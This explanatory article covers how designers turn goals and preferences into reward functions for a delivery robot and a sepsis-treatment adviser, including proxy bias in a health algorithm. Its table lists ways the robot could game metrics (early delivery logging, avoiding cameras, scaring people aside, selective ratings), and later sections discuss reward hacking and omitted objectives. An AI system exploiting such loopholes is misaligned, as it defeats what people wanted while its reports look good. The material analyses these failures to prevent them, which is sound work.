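# Specifying goals and preferences for service robots and clinical decision systems

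## What goals and preferences are, for a robot and for a medical system

In artificial intelligence, specifying goals and preferences means writing down what people want from a machine in a form its software can use. Some of what they want is easy to state, such as bringing Sam a coffee or keeping a patient alive. The rest involves trade-offs, such as how much spilled milk to accept for a faster delivery, or how much strain on the kidneys a doctor should accept for better blood pressure. A program that chooses its own actions makes these trade-offs whether or not its designers discussed them.

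Researchers call anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them an *agent*, including robots, advisory programs and even thermostats. The website of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, artint.info, gives the example of a thermostat whose design contains a preference for rooms at a pleasant temperature, although the device arguably knows nothing about it. A robot's "preferences" are best understood the same way. They are usually the designer's, but users can sometimes supply goals while the machine runs.

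### A drinks robot and a sepsis adviser

On 14 May 2026 Hyundai and Kia put three kinds of robot to work at their headquarters in the Yangjae district of Seoul. The group's chair said the company wanted to test them extensively there before sending them to customers (asiae.co.kr, *Hyundai Motor Group's Yangjae Headquarters Transformed into a Robotics Test Bed*). One of the three, DAL-e Delivery, brings drinks from the in-house café to employees on the first three floors. According to Hyundai Motor Group, it steers around obstacles, rides a lift reserved for robots, and uses face recognition to match the drink to the person. The journalist 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자는 커피, 현대차는 순찰…사옥에 출근한 로봇들* that it carries up to 16 cups a trip. In *현대차·기아 양재사옥, 로봇친화빌딩으로 진화…관수·배송·보안 로봇 투입*, 이 reports that employees order by phone app and that the same model also works at a Hallym University hospital.

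The medical system advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm. The system uses the patient's measurements to recommend how much of each to give next, and the doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation.

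### Goals, rankings and trade-offs

Poole and Mackworth list preference as one of ten dimensions along which an agent's design can be simple or complex. In artint.info's *1.5 Agent Design Space*, they divide it into goals and what they call complex preferences.

An *achievement goal* is a condition that must be true at the end, such as "Sam has coffee". A *maintenance goal* is a condition that must stay true throughout. The textbook's robot has to bring Sam a coffee and a banana (achievement) without making a mess or hurting anyone (maintenance). An inspector can check an achievement goal by looking only at the last moment, but needs the whole *trajectory*, the complete course of events from the café to Sam's desk, to check a maintenance goal. Maintenance goals are often safety goals, according to artint.info's *6.1 Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, which also defines a *transient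 goal* as one that must come true at some point along the way. Holding the cup is a transient goal for a delivery robot, since it later has to let go. For the sepsis adviser, "the patient leaves hospital alive" is an achievement goal, and "blood pressure stays above the level the doctors chose" is a maintenance goal.

Even the goal of delivering coffee needs careful definition. Hyundai Motor Group describes drinks arriving directly with employees, while 박 describes a run to a pick-up zone on each floor, so the job could be done when the cup reaches the zone or only when it reaches the employee's hand. Poole and Mackworth raise a similar question about their own robot, which may not know whether a cup on someone's desk counts as a delivery, because that can depend on whose desk it is.

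An *ordinal preference* is a ranking. For example, Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea. Any numbers in the right order, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1, represent this ranking equally well because only the order matters. In a *cardinal preference*, the size of the differences matters too. In the textbook's example, Sam will tolerate more mess from making the coffee if it tastes exceptionally good, and will trade waiting time against the type of drink.

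A ranking of drinks alone doesn't show whether someone would prefer a cappuccino in fifteen minutes or a black coffee in three. A designer could rank all ninety combinations of three drinks and thirty possible waits, which would be enough if the robot could predict exactly what each plan leads to. When it can't, designers use *utility*, a number for each outcome, to compare uncertain choices by their averages. These numbers still depend on preferences, and artint.info's *9 Planning with Uncertainty* derives the way of measuring preferences from axioms about what a rational agent prefers.

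In an example from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, a doctor has to consider suffering, life expectancy, quality of life, the ability to justify the decision in a lawsuit, and costs to the patient, the doctor and society. The textbook says these "invariably" conflict. Being able to justify a decision in court protects the doctor at least as much as the patient, so a hospital might reasonably keep it out of a program's objective. But doctors do weigh it, and a program that learns from their choices may pick it up anyway. The textbook also describes a diagnostic assistant whose goal is to "fix what is wrong", and then lists what that goal leaves out: pain, cost, side effects, and the chance that the diagnosis is mistaken.

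### Why a bare goal is not enough

Suppose the robot's only goal is that Sam has coffee. One plan takes three minutes and uses the robots' lift. In another, the robot takes forty minutes, bumps a visitor's ankle and spills milk along the way. Sam has coffee at the end of both, so the goal is no reason to choose the first. If the coffee machine is broken, every plan fails, and judged by the goal alone, bringing Sam tea is no better than sitting in the corridor all afternoon.

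Computer scientists had described both gaps decades before Hyundai's robot entered service. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) wrote that goals provide no basis for choosing among plans that all succeed, and "no guidance whatever" when no plan does. They expected these problems in every realistic situation, because actions have uncertain effects and people can get part of what they want. Both conditions apply to treating sepsis. No course of treatment makes survival certain, so a program that searches for a plan sure to achieve it will find none to recommend.

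The obvious fix is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal. Wellman and Doyle accept this for a single game of chess, where the probability of winning is a sensible way to score a position midway through, but they note that chess also has draws, and matches and tournaments in which some games count for more than others. The fix lets the sepsis adviser make a recommendation, but it can also produce strange behaviour. Poole and Mackworth describe a tutoring program that tries to maximise the probability that a student knows a concept. It keeps teaching and retesting because there is always a slight chance that a mistake came from misunderstanding rather than boredom. A coffee robot designed the same way would keep returning to Sam's desk to check the cup.

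Wellman and Doyle present and then reject the most direct definition of a goal, which allows only two outcomes. Under this definition, having the goal that Sam has coffee means preferring G ("Sam has coffee") to ¬G ("Sam has no coffee"). Any utility function u with u(G) > u(¬G) represents this preference, whether the values are 1 and 0 or 7 and 3.

They object that in planning software a goal usually marks a commitment to pursue something as well as a judgement that it is desirable, and the two-valued preference covers only the judgement. They admit that their own replacement has the same limitation. The two-valued preference also deals with one goal at a time, without specifying how to combine several or trade them off. Their most serious objection is that G groups together outcomes of very different value. Their example is the hungry monkey, a stock character of planning research, whose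 goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel on the way. Many of these are worse than many outcomes without bananas. Yet an analyst who judged the monkey only by its goal would find nothing irrational in its pursuing bananas regardless of the consequences.

Adding more goals of the same kind doesn't help. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, proved this in a short theorem with the title "No tradeoffs". Give the robot two goals, coffee delivered and nobody hurt, and read each one absolutely, so that every outcome that meets the goal is at least as good as every outcome that misses it. Then compare two mixed results:

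- A: Sam has coffee and a visitor is hurt.
- B: Sam has no coffee and nobody is hurt.

A is at least as good as B by the coffee goal, and B is at least as good as A by the safety goal, so the two tie. The same happens with any number of logically independent goals, and the only grades left are total success, partial success and total failure. Almost any designer would choose B, but on this reading the designer has no way to express that preference.

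### Goals as preferences with all else equal

Wellman and Doyle fix this by calling G a goal if an outcome with G is always at least as good as the otherwise identical outcome without it. Coffee is then better than no coffee when the floor is clean in both cases, or when there is a puddle in both. The definition doesn't rank coffee with a puddle against no coffee with a clean floor, which seems right, since the two goals alone don't determine the answer. The absolute reading forced a tie between these outcomes. To rank them under this definition, the designer has to state how strongly people feel about each goal.

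The definition also rules out some apparent goals. Wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one in the rain but worse under a roof, so neither wearing one nor leaving it off is a goal with all else equal. Wellman and Doyle suggest using the more fundamental goal "I am dry" instead. Breaking a goal into parts can also fail, because the parts may not be goals themselves. To make coffee, a robot must both place a cup under the spout and start the pour. Placing the cup without pouring wastes a cup, and pouring without the cup spills coffee on the floor, so a robot that can do only one of the two should do neither. Doyle and colleagues give the abstract form of this ordering, in which "p and q" is desirable although neither p nor q is.

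Partial success can be worse than none, which is a problem for attempts to repair bare goals by giving partial credit. In *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, Boutilier (1993) observed that missing a deadline by a little can be worse than ignoring the task. He proposed conditional goals instead, in which "if A, then ideally B" holds when B is true in the best of the situations where A is true. For example, ideally Sam has a cappuccino, but if the coffee machine is broken, ideally Sam has tea. The second statement follows from Sam's ranking of drinks, so here even an ordinal preference identifies the best remaining option, which the bare goal could not do.

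Wellman and Doyle still regard goals as a workable approximation to preferences. A full utility function tends to take a lot of computation, while a goal narrows the search and gives a simple test of when to stop. This approximation is probably good enough most of the time for a drinks robot on an ordinary morning. It looks much weaker for sepsis, where a patient may survive with lasting damage and the differences among survivors matter a great deal.

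### States, actions, rewards and policies

Both machines act repeatedly, and each action changes what they can do next. The standard mathematical description of this kind of problem is the *Markov decision process*, which artint.info's *12.5 Decision Processes* defines as having four parts.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, what it carries, how full its battery is, and whether Sam has coffee. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as driving to the lift or waiting. The *dynamics*, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, since the lift may be busy or a wheel may slip. The *reward function*, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each such step. Rewards spread utility over time, so a designer can penalize every minute of delay as well as reward the delivery.

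"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. If Sam minds cold coffee, the state must include the minutes since the café poured it, or no reward function can account for the cooling. For the sepsis adviser, the state is a summary of the patient's measurements and the actions are doses, but deciding what to reward is much harder.

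A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy is one whose expected total is at least as high as any other's from every state. The textbook's smallest example has Sam choosing each weekend between partying and relaxing. When healthy, Sam gets a reward of 10 for partying and 7 for relaxing; when sick, 2 and 0. Partying pays more on the day in both states. But a healthy Sam who parties has a 30% chance of falling sick, against 5% after relaxing, and a sick Sam recovers with probability 0.5 by relaxing and only 0.1 by partying. If each weekend counts for 0.8 of the one before, the long-run value under the best policy comes to 35.71 for a healthy Sam and 23.81 for a sick one. The sick Sam's choice is then:

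- relax: 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 35.71 + 0.5 × 23.81) = 23.81
- party: 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 35.71 + 0.9 × 23.81) = 22.00

So the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. The method derives this policy from the rewards and probabilities, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. This is very convenient, but it also makes mistakes hard to trace, because a wrong number in the reward function shows up only indirectly, as odd behaviour.

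A goal fits into this scheme as a reward for entering a state where everything stops. The designer must also choose how to combine rewards over time. A plain total with no penalty for time gives coffee after three minutes the same score as coffee after three hours, just as the bare goal does. Discounting, the 0.8 in Sam's weekends, favours the earlier delivery. Averaging over an endless run ignores any finite stretch of high or low rewards. In an example on artint.info, a reward of 1,000,000 followed by 1s for ever has the same average as 0 followed by 1s for ever. A robot that runs indefinitely and is scored this way could injure someone in its first week without lowering its average.

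Discounted sums of rewards also rest on assumptions that Poole and Mackworth call "quite strong". For example, the assumptions don't allow two things to be worth more together than apart, such as coffee now and the milk for it a few minutes later. Designers usually engineer the rewards so that the assumptions hold. In this example, they could record in the state that Sam is still waiting for milk.

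### The order of the designer's work

In *1.6 Prototypical Applications*, from the artint.info textbook, the designer of a delivery robot must specify its goals (what to deliver and when) and its preferences about trade-offs, such as speed against safety. Turning these into a working reward function takes several steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

The designer first lists the objectives, including those of people who use the corridor but never order coffee, and chooses for each one something that a sensor or a record can measure. The designer then chooses between a ranking and a numerical scale, a choice that depends largely on how uncertain the outcomes are. Next, the designer sets limits that no gain elsewhere may override. This comes before assigning any weights, since an outcome that has been ruled out may not need a numerical value. Within those limits, someone has to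 find out how much of one measured quantity people would give up for another, by asking them or by watching what they choose. The last step is to test the machine, both before and after it goes into use, and a bad result often sends the designer back to the list of objectives.

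## Listing the objectives and choosing what to measure

An office manager asked what a drinks robot should do will probably mix ends with means, saying that it should be quick, avoid spills, use the back corridor and take the robots' lift. The manager wants a short wait for its own sake, but wants the robot to use the back corridor only because it is usually empty. If the designer rewards the robot for using that corridor, it will keep doing so even on days when the main one is faster.

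*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a procedure for non-experts to turn a task described in ordinary language into a linear reward function, which multiplies each measured quantity by a weight and adds up the results. The last step is to set the weights by asking people to compare outcomes.

### Asking why each aim matters

The designer writes down every aim anyone can think of, then asks why each one is important. If the answer is another aim, the designer asks the same question about it. The process ends when the remaining aims, which Shi and Knox call *fundamental objectives*, cover the original list. They took the approach from Ralph Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, which advises people to work out what they value before looking at their options.

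In the example of a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" matter because they save time, and "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" matter because they save money. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" become fewer collisions and less discomfort for the passenger. Some aims are already fundamental and stay on the list unchanged.

For the sepsis adviser, a doctor might begin with the objective "raise the blood pressure". The purpose is to get enough blood to the organs so that the patient survives without lasting damage. Raising blood pressure is therefore a means to an end, and a program with no other objective would keep increasing the drug doses after they had stopped helping.

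Shi and Knox leave the designer to decide when the list is good enough. If the designer stops asking "why" too early, the list will still include means to other objectives. Asking too many times leads to "maximise happiness", which no robot can measure. It is probably sensible to stop at the last objective that the machine can noticeably affect.

### Choosing a measurement for each objective

Each fundamental objective needs at least one *outcome variable*, a measurable quantity that stands for it. For the car journey, Shi and Knox suggest trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars, and a passenger satisfaction score. For collisions, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Either would also be high when a car brakes sharply to avoid a cyclist, which shows how difficult it is to choose a good variable.

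Designers commonly face three problems when choosing what to measure. If no measurement exists for an objective, the designer can break the objective into more concrete parts. If the quantity can't be observed during training, the designer may be able to observe something that causes it. If the machine could improve a measurement without serving the objective, the designer can add other measurements, so that the only practical way to do well on all of them is to do roughly what people want.

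Here is how the procedure might go for the coffee robot:

| Stated aim | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable | How the robot could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fastest route | Sam waits less | Minutes from order to delivery | Log the delivery on reaching Sam's floor, before Sam has the cup |
| Keep the tray level | The floors stay clean | Spills that corridor cameras record | Choose routes without cameras |
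| Slow down near people | Nobody gets hurt | Contacts that the bumper registers | Drive so fast that people jump out of the way |
| Stay out of the way | Other people can use the corridor | Seconds anyone stands waiting within a metre of the robot | Block a doorway so completely that people go round another way |
| Bring the right drink | Sam enjoys the drink | Sam's rating in the app | Ask for ratings only after good deliveries |

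A program that searches for the policy with the highest total reward will use a loophole if it finds one, even without any intent to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects such cases, reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. It recommends that developers distrust a new objective even after extensive experiments.

In addition to the bumper's contact count, the designer could count how often the robot passes at speed within half a metre of someone, and how many people complain. A robot that frightens people out of its path would then have no contacts but would score poorly on the other two measures.

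### Dropping the duplicates

By now the list is usually longer than necessary. Each measurement takes resources, and some add little because others already determine them. Shi and Knox ask the designer to draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A variable counts as *covered* if the designer measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of its direct causes are covered. The designer then looks for the set of measurements that covers every variable they care about using the fewest resources.

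Suppose the designer cares about how long Sam waits and how hot the coffee is at handover. Timing the wait costs 1 unit because the robot has a clock, and measuring the temperature costs 5 because every cup needs a probe. If the café always pours at the same temperature into the same kind of cup, only the wait affects the temperature. The designer can then time the wait and work out the temperature from it, at a cost of 1 instead of 6.

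If some cups have lids, the graph needs a second arrow into temperature, from "has a lid", and timing the wait alone no longer covers temperature. Checking for a lid costs 1, so the lowest-cost set becomes the wait and the lid, at a total cost of 2.

Shi and Knox prove that this problem is equivalent to a well-known problem about flow through a network. In the network version, each variable is a pipe whose capacity is its cost, and flow along the arrows is unlimited. A set of measurements covers the variables the designer cares about exactly when closing the measured pipes cuts every path to them from the root causes. A theorem that Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956 shows that the minimum cost of such a cut equals the maximum flow, and standard algorithms find a minimum-cost cut quickly even in large graphs. Where the costs or arrows are uncertain, Shi and Knox suggest starting from a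 reasonable list and replacing expensive variables with causes that cost less to measure until the list fits the budget.

The proof is sound, but it assumes the graph is correct. A designer who left lids out of the graph would get a provably optimal answer to the wrong problem. Rewarding lids also rewards a means, and the "why" questions were supposed to remove means from the list of objectives. A robot that could ask the café for lids would earn points for putting one even on an iced latte. Pruning can also conflict with the advice on gaming, because a measurement that looks redundant in the graph may be the one that exposes a loophole. I expect a careful designer would keep some duplicate measurements for safety objectives and prune more freely elsewhere.

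Shi and Knox report no test of the procedure on people, so it is unclear whether it helps non-experts write better lists. The closest evidence is in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026). One language model played a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and the two discussed a task, chose measurable features and wrote them as code. A second stage fitted weights from comparisons of imagined outcomes. On three simulated tasks (pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway driving), the resulting reward functions matched the intended ranking of outcomes more closely than reward functions that a language model wrote directly. Giving that model an extremely detailed description of the reward often worked no better than giving it none.

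These results suggest that working through features and comparisons works better than asking for a finished formula. They don't isolate the benefit of the discussion, because the comparisons also supplied information. All the comparisons came from a formula or a language model, so the study doesn't show how well real stakeholders would do.

### A poor proxy: health costs for health needs

A designer can list the right objective and still choose a measure that doesn't capture it. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They use commercial software to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance records don't record need, so the developer of one widely used product trained it to predict each patient's medical costs. Cost seemed a reasonable substitute because sicker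 patients generally cost more to treat.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the software's scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

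At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

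The software didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, and more accurate cost predictions would have reproduced that gap. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to differences in trust and in how doctors treat patients.

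They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicts | Highest-risk group's share of all costs | Its share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

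All three measures of need seemed defensible, yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled between the first and the last. A designer who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed this. Doctors' review corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The sepsis adviser may have the same problem, since it relies on the doctor's judgement to catch the program's mistakes.

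The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures describe bias in the scores and don't measure what happened to patients afterwards. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to include improvements in a later version.

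The wider problem has persisted since that repair. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a later set of slides by the research team, reports bias "almost everywhere we looked", including in disease prediction and operational decisions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) warns of similar problems in programs that learn treatment policies. Rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and rewarding adherence can ignore whether the treatment helps. Death is a less ambiguous outcome but a sparse signal, which is one reason designers look for substitutes.

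### An objective missing from the list

Accurate measurements don't help with an objective that nobody wrote down. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together indefinitely. The designer scores the robot on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and the robot maximizes that score.

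They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise its own score.

Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes, whose values add up to the total benefit and whose squares can sum to at most 100. The same arithmetic can describe an office where the robot's score includes only promptness and drink quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the robot trades the omitted pair evenly for the pair in its score:

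| Stage | Promptness | Drink quality | Clear corridors | Quiet | Robot's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot's score rises throughout, but the true total benefit peaks midway and ends below where it started. A designer who tested the robot only during the first half would see both rise.

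The loss here is small because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. For any level of benefit, however low, optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes the true benefit to that level or below if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This requires that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to guarantee this requirement.

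The harm from omitting an objective depends heavily on how bad the outcome it covers can get. A noisy corridor is unpleasant only up to a point, whereas an injury or a failed kidney can outweigh everything the machine achieves. A designer with limited time should search hardest for missing objectives that concern severe harms.

The theorem also assumes that the robot can keep optimising without limit, but a robot that carries 16 cups between three floors can't get much faster by making the office noisier. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about fixed objectives that score only outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system produces catastrophic results, while simple or random behaviour is safe and the right limit on capability yields useful results. They also note that most known cases of reward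 hacking have been benign. This is reassuring about today's drinks robot, but less so about using the same reward function in a much more capable successor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain, but the robot must then protect things nobody has listed. The second is to revise the score regularly so that it names whichever attributes would currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the table, those are promptness and drink quality at the start. By the midway point, all four attributes are equally valuable at the margin, and the designer should stop the robot or change its score. Regular revision works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste the resources it takes from the omitted attributes. If it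 might waste them, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers will still leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat its written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

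"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on land with dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava. Her reward function has no meaningful value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so her choice of function is not evidence that lava is safe.

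Their method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the training environment. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

where w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, w\* the set she really wants, and M̃ the training environment. The term φ̃ describes the average behaviour that her written weights produce there, such as how much grass the robot crosses, and β expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible w\*, given what she wrote. The robot samples several possibilities and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them.

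Suppose the coffee robot comes to a strip of unfamiliar floor. Crossing takes 6 steps, 2 of them on the strip, and going round takes 10. Each step costs 1 point. The designer's tests had no such floor, so the extra value of a step on it could equally well be −10, 0 or +10:

- cross: −26, −6 or +14, with an average of −6
- go round: −10 in every case

A robot that used the average would cross, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out, while one that prepared for the worst case would go around.

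Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered it less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had matched in training gave different readings for lava, and one of them registered it as the target. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into the three familiar types, since it could label lava as a target.

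This caution can also make a robot avoid things that are valuable. The coffee robot would have gone round the strip even if it had been worth +10 a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unexpected pots of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer instead. A drinks robot moving from an office to a hospital, for example, could stop and ask about a drip stand. The method is also slow in complex environments because it has to solve a planning problem as part of the inference. It works only if the true reward is close to one of the linear functions under consideration, and it relies on a simple model of how designers make mistakes. The experiments used simulated designers, not people.

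Inverse reward design also assumes that the written objective worked reasonably well where the designer tried it. The hospital software violated that assumption, because cost was already a poor measure of need among the patients in its training data. A robot or program can't detect that kind of error by checking whether a new situation differs from its training data. Someone has to compare the proxy with a more direct measure of the objective, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions.

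## Choosing between a ranking and a numerical scale

After choosing what to measure, the designer decides how much information about people's preferences the system needs. A ranking is easy to obtain, but it can fail when the robot has to choose between a sure result and a gamble.

Suppose the machine near Sam's desk always makes black coffee. The café at the far end of the building makes a cappuccino with probability 0.6, and sends tea when its milk frother breaks down. Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea, and the robot has time for only one trip. If cappuccino is worth 1, tea 0 and black coffee b, the average values are:

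- far café: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- near machine: b

The robot should go to the café only if b is below 0.6, but the ranking implies only that b lies between 0 and 1. The scores 3, 2 and 1 match Sam's ranking and make b 0.5, so the robot goes to the café. The scores 100, 99 and 1 also match the ranking, but they make b about 0.99, so the robot goes to the near machine. A designer who enters 3, 2 and 1 just to record the order has therefore also decided, probably without noticing, how much risk Sam should take.

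### When it makes sense to compare averages

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed that comparing gambles by their average utility follows from four conditions on a person's preferences. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate these conditions for machines that act repeatedly. For Sam's drinks, where a certain drink counts as a gamble with one outcome, they are:

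- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, Sam prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if Sam likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then Sam likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee, Sam also prefers a coin toss between cappuccino and tea to a coin toss between black coffee and tea. The same holds for any odds and any third drink.
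- *Continuity*: there is some probability p at which Sam is indifferent between a certain black coffee and a gamble that gives cappuccino with probability p and tea otherwise.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function exists whose average for each gamble ranks the gambles in the same order as the person does. Continuity also gives a way to find b. The gamble's average utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so if Sam is indifferent at p = 0.75, then b is 0.75 and the robot should use the near machine.

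Decades of psychology experiments have found that people often break these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that the goals someone would state on reflection are separate from how that person behaves when pursuing them. This reply is fair for a designer who can ask Sam to think again, but less so for a program that learns Sam's preferences from Sam's choices.

The utilities are unique only up to a change of scale. The designer can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant, just as a thermometer can show Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying by 10 and adding 5 turns 1, b and 0 into 15, 10b + 5 and 5. The café is then worth 11, and it still beats the machine only when b is below 0.6. Squaring the original utilities keeps their order but can change the choice. If b is 0.7, the near machine wins before squaring, but squaring reduces its utility to 0.49 and the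 café wins.

There is even less freedom to change the numbers when a robot collects a reward at every step. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each one-minute step of delay. Adding 1 point to every step removes the penalty for delay, and adding 2 points rewards the robot for delaying.

| What the numbers represent | Changes that never alter a choice | A change that can alter choices |
|---|---|---|
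| A ranking of certain outcomes | Any change that keeps the order | Swapping two outcomes |
| Utilities of uncertain outcomes | Multiplying all by one positive number, or adding one constant to all | Squaring |
| Rewards at each step | Multiplying all by one positive number | Adding a constant to every step |

### Why a designer might stay with a ranking

Designers often have no good reason for the numbers they pick. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that even the usual scoring of a game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, is arbitrary, and that a different scoring can change how a program plays. Their medical example has three outcomes: the patient is healthy, unchanged or dead. Any three numbers imply how many cures would justify one death. If healthy is 1, unchanged 0 and dead −10, a treatment that cures eleven patients for every one it kills scores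 higher than no treatment. Few doctors would agree to put that trade-off in writing, but they would all agree that healthy is better than unchanged and unchanged is better than dead.

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) add in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* that forbidding such exchanges altogether requires an infinite penalty, which software can't average. In practice designers use a very large number instead, as they have for death in simulated cancer trials, so the exchanges are still allowed, but at a more extreme rate.

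Numbers are also harder to get from people than rankings. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, observes that a full numerical calibration takes at least as many questions as there are possible situations. A delivery described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible situations. The kind of linear reward function that Shi and Knox recommend avoids most of this work because it needs only one weight per measurement. But the person still has to answer questions about gambles or exchanges, and Boutilier notes that users may not have ready answers. People also use scores differently, so one employee may give a drink 7 out of 10 and another may give it 5, even when both would rank all the drinks in the same order.

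Finally, a wrong ranking is probably easier to fix than wrong weights. Suppose the coffee robot spills drinks because it is hurrying. Zap and colleagues argue that if its objective is a ranked list, the fault can only be an item in the wrong place, and the designer can move it. If the objective is a set of weights, any of them could be wrong, and correcting one may upset a balance elsewhere. Zap and colleagues don't test this argument on designers, but it should seem plausible to anyone who has adjusted a scoring formula by hand.

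### Choosing between gambles with only an order

A robot that has only a ranking still needs a rule for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. It could compare their worst cases, a strategy Boutilier calls *maximin*. The café's worst result is tea and the machine's is black coffee, so the robot uses the machine. It would do so even if the café sent tea only once in a thousand trips, because the rule ignores probability.

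A less extreme rule compares the median outcomes. More than half of the café trips end with a cappuccino, so that is the café's median result, and the robot goes there. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, developed a learning algorithm that maximises the median or any other percentile instead of the average. A cautious designer could choose the 30th percentile, counting from the worst result, where the café's result is tea and the robot stays with the machine. But somebody still has to choose the percentile, and any outcome rarer than that percentile has no effect on the decision, such as a disaster on one trip in twenty when the rule uses the 10th percentile.

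Joppen and Fürnkranz use the probability of beating the alternative:

Pr(a ≻ b) = Pr(a's outcome is better) + ½ Pr(the outcomes are equally good)

When there are more than two actions, each action's score is its average probability of beating the others. The café beats the machine with probability 0.6, so this rule also sends the robot to the café.

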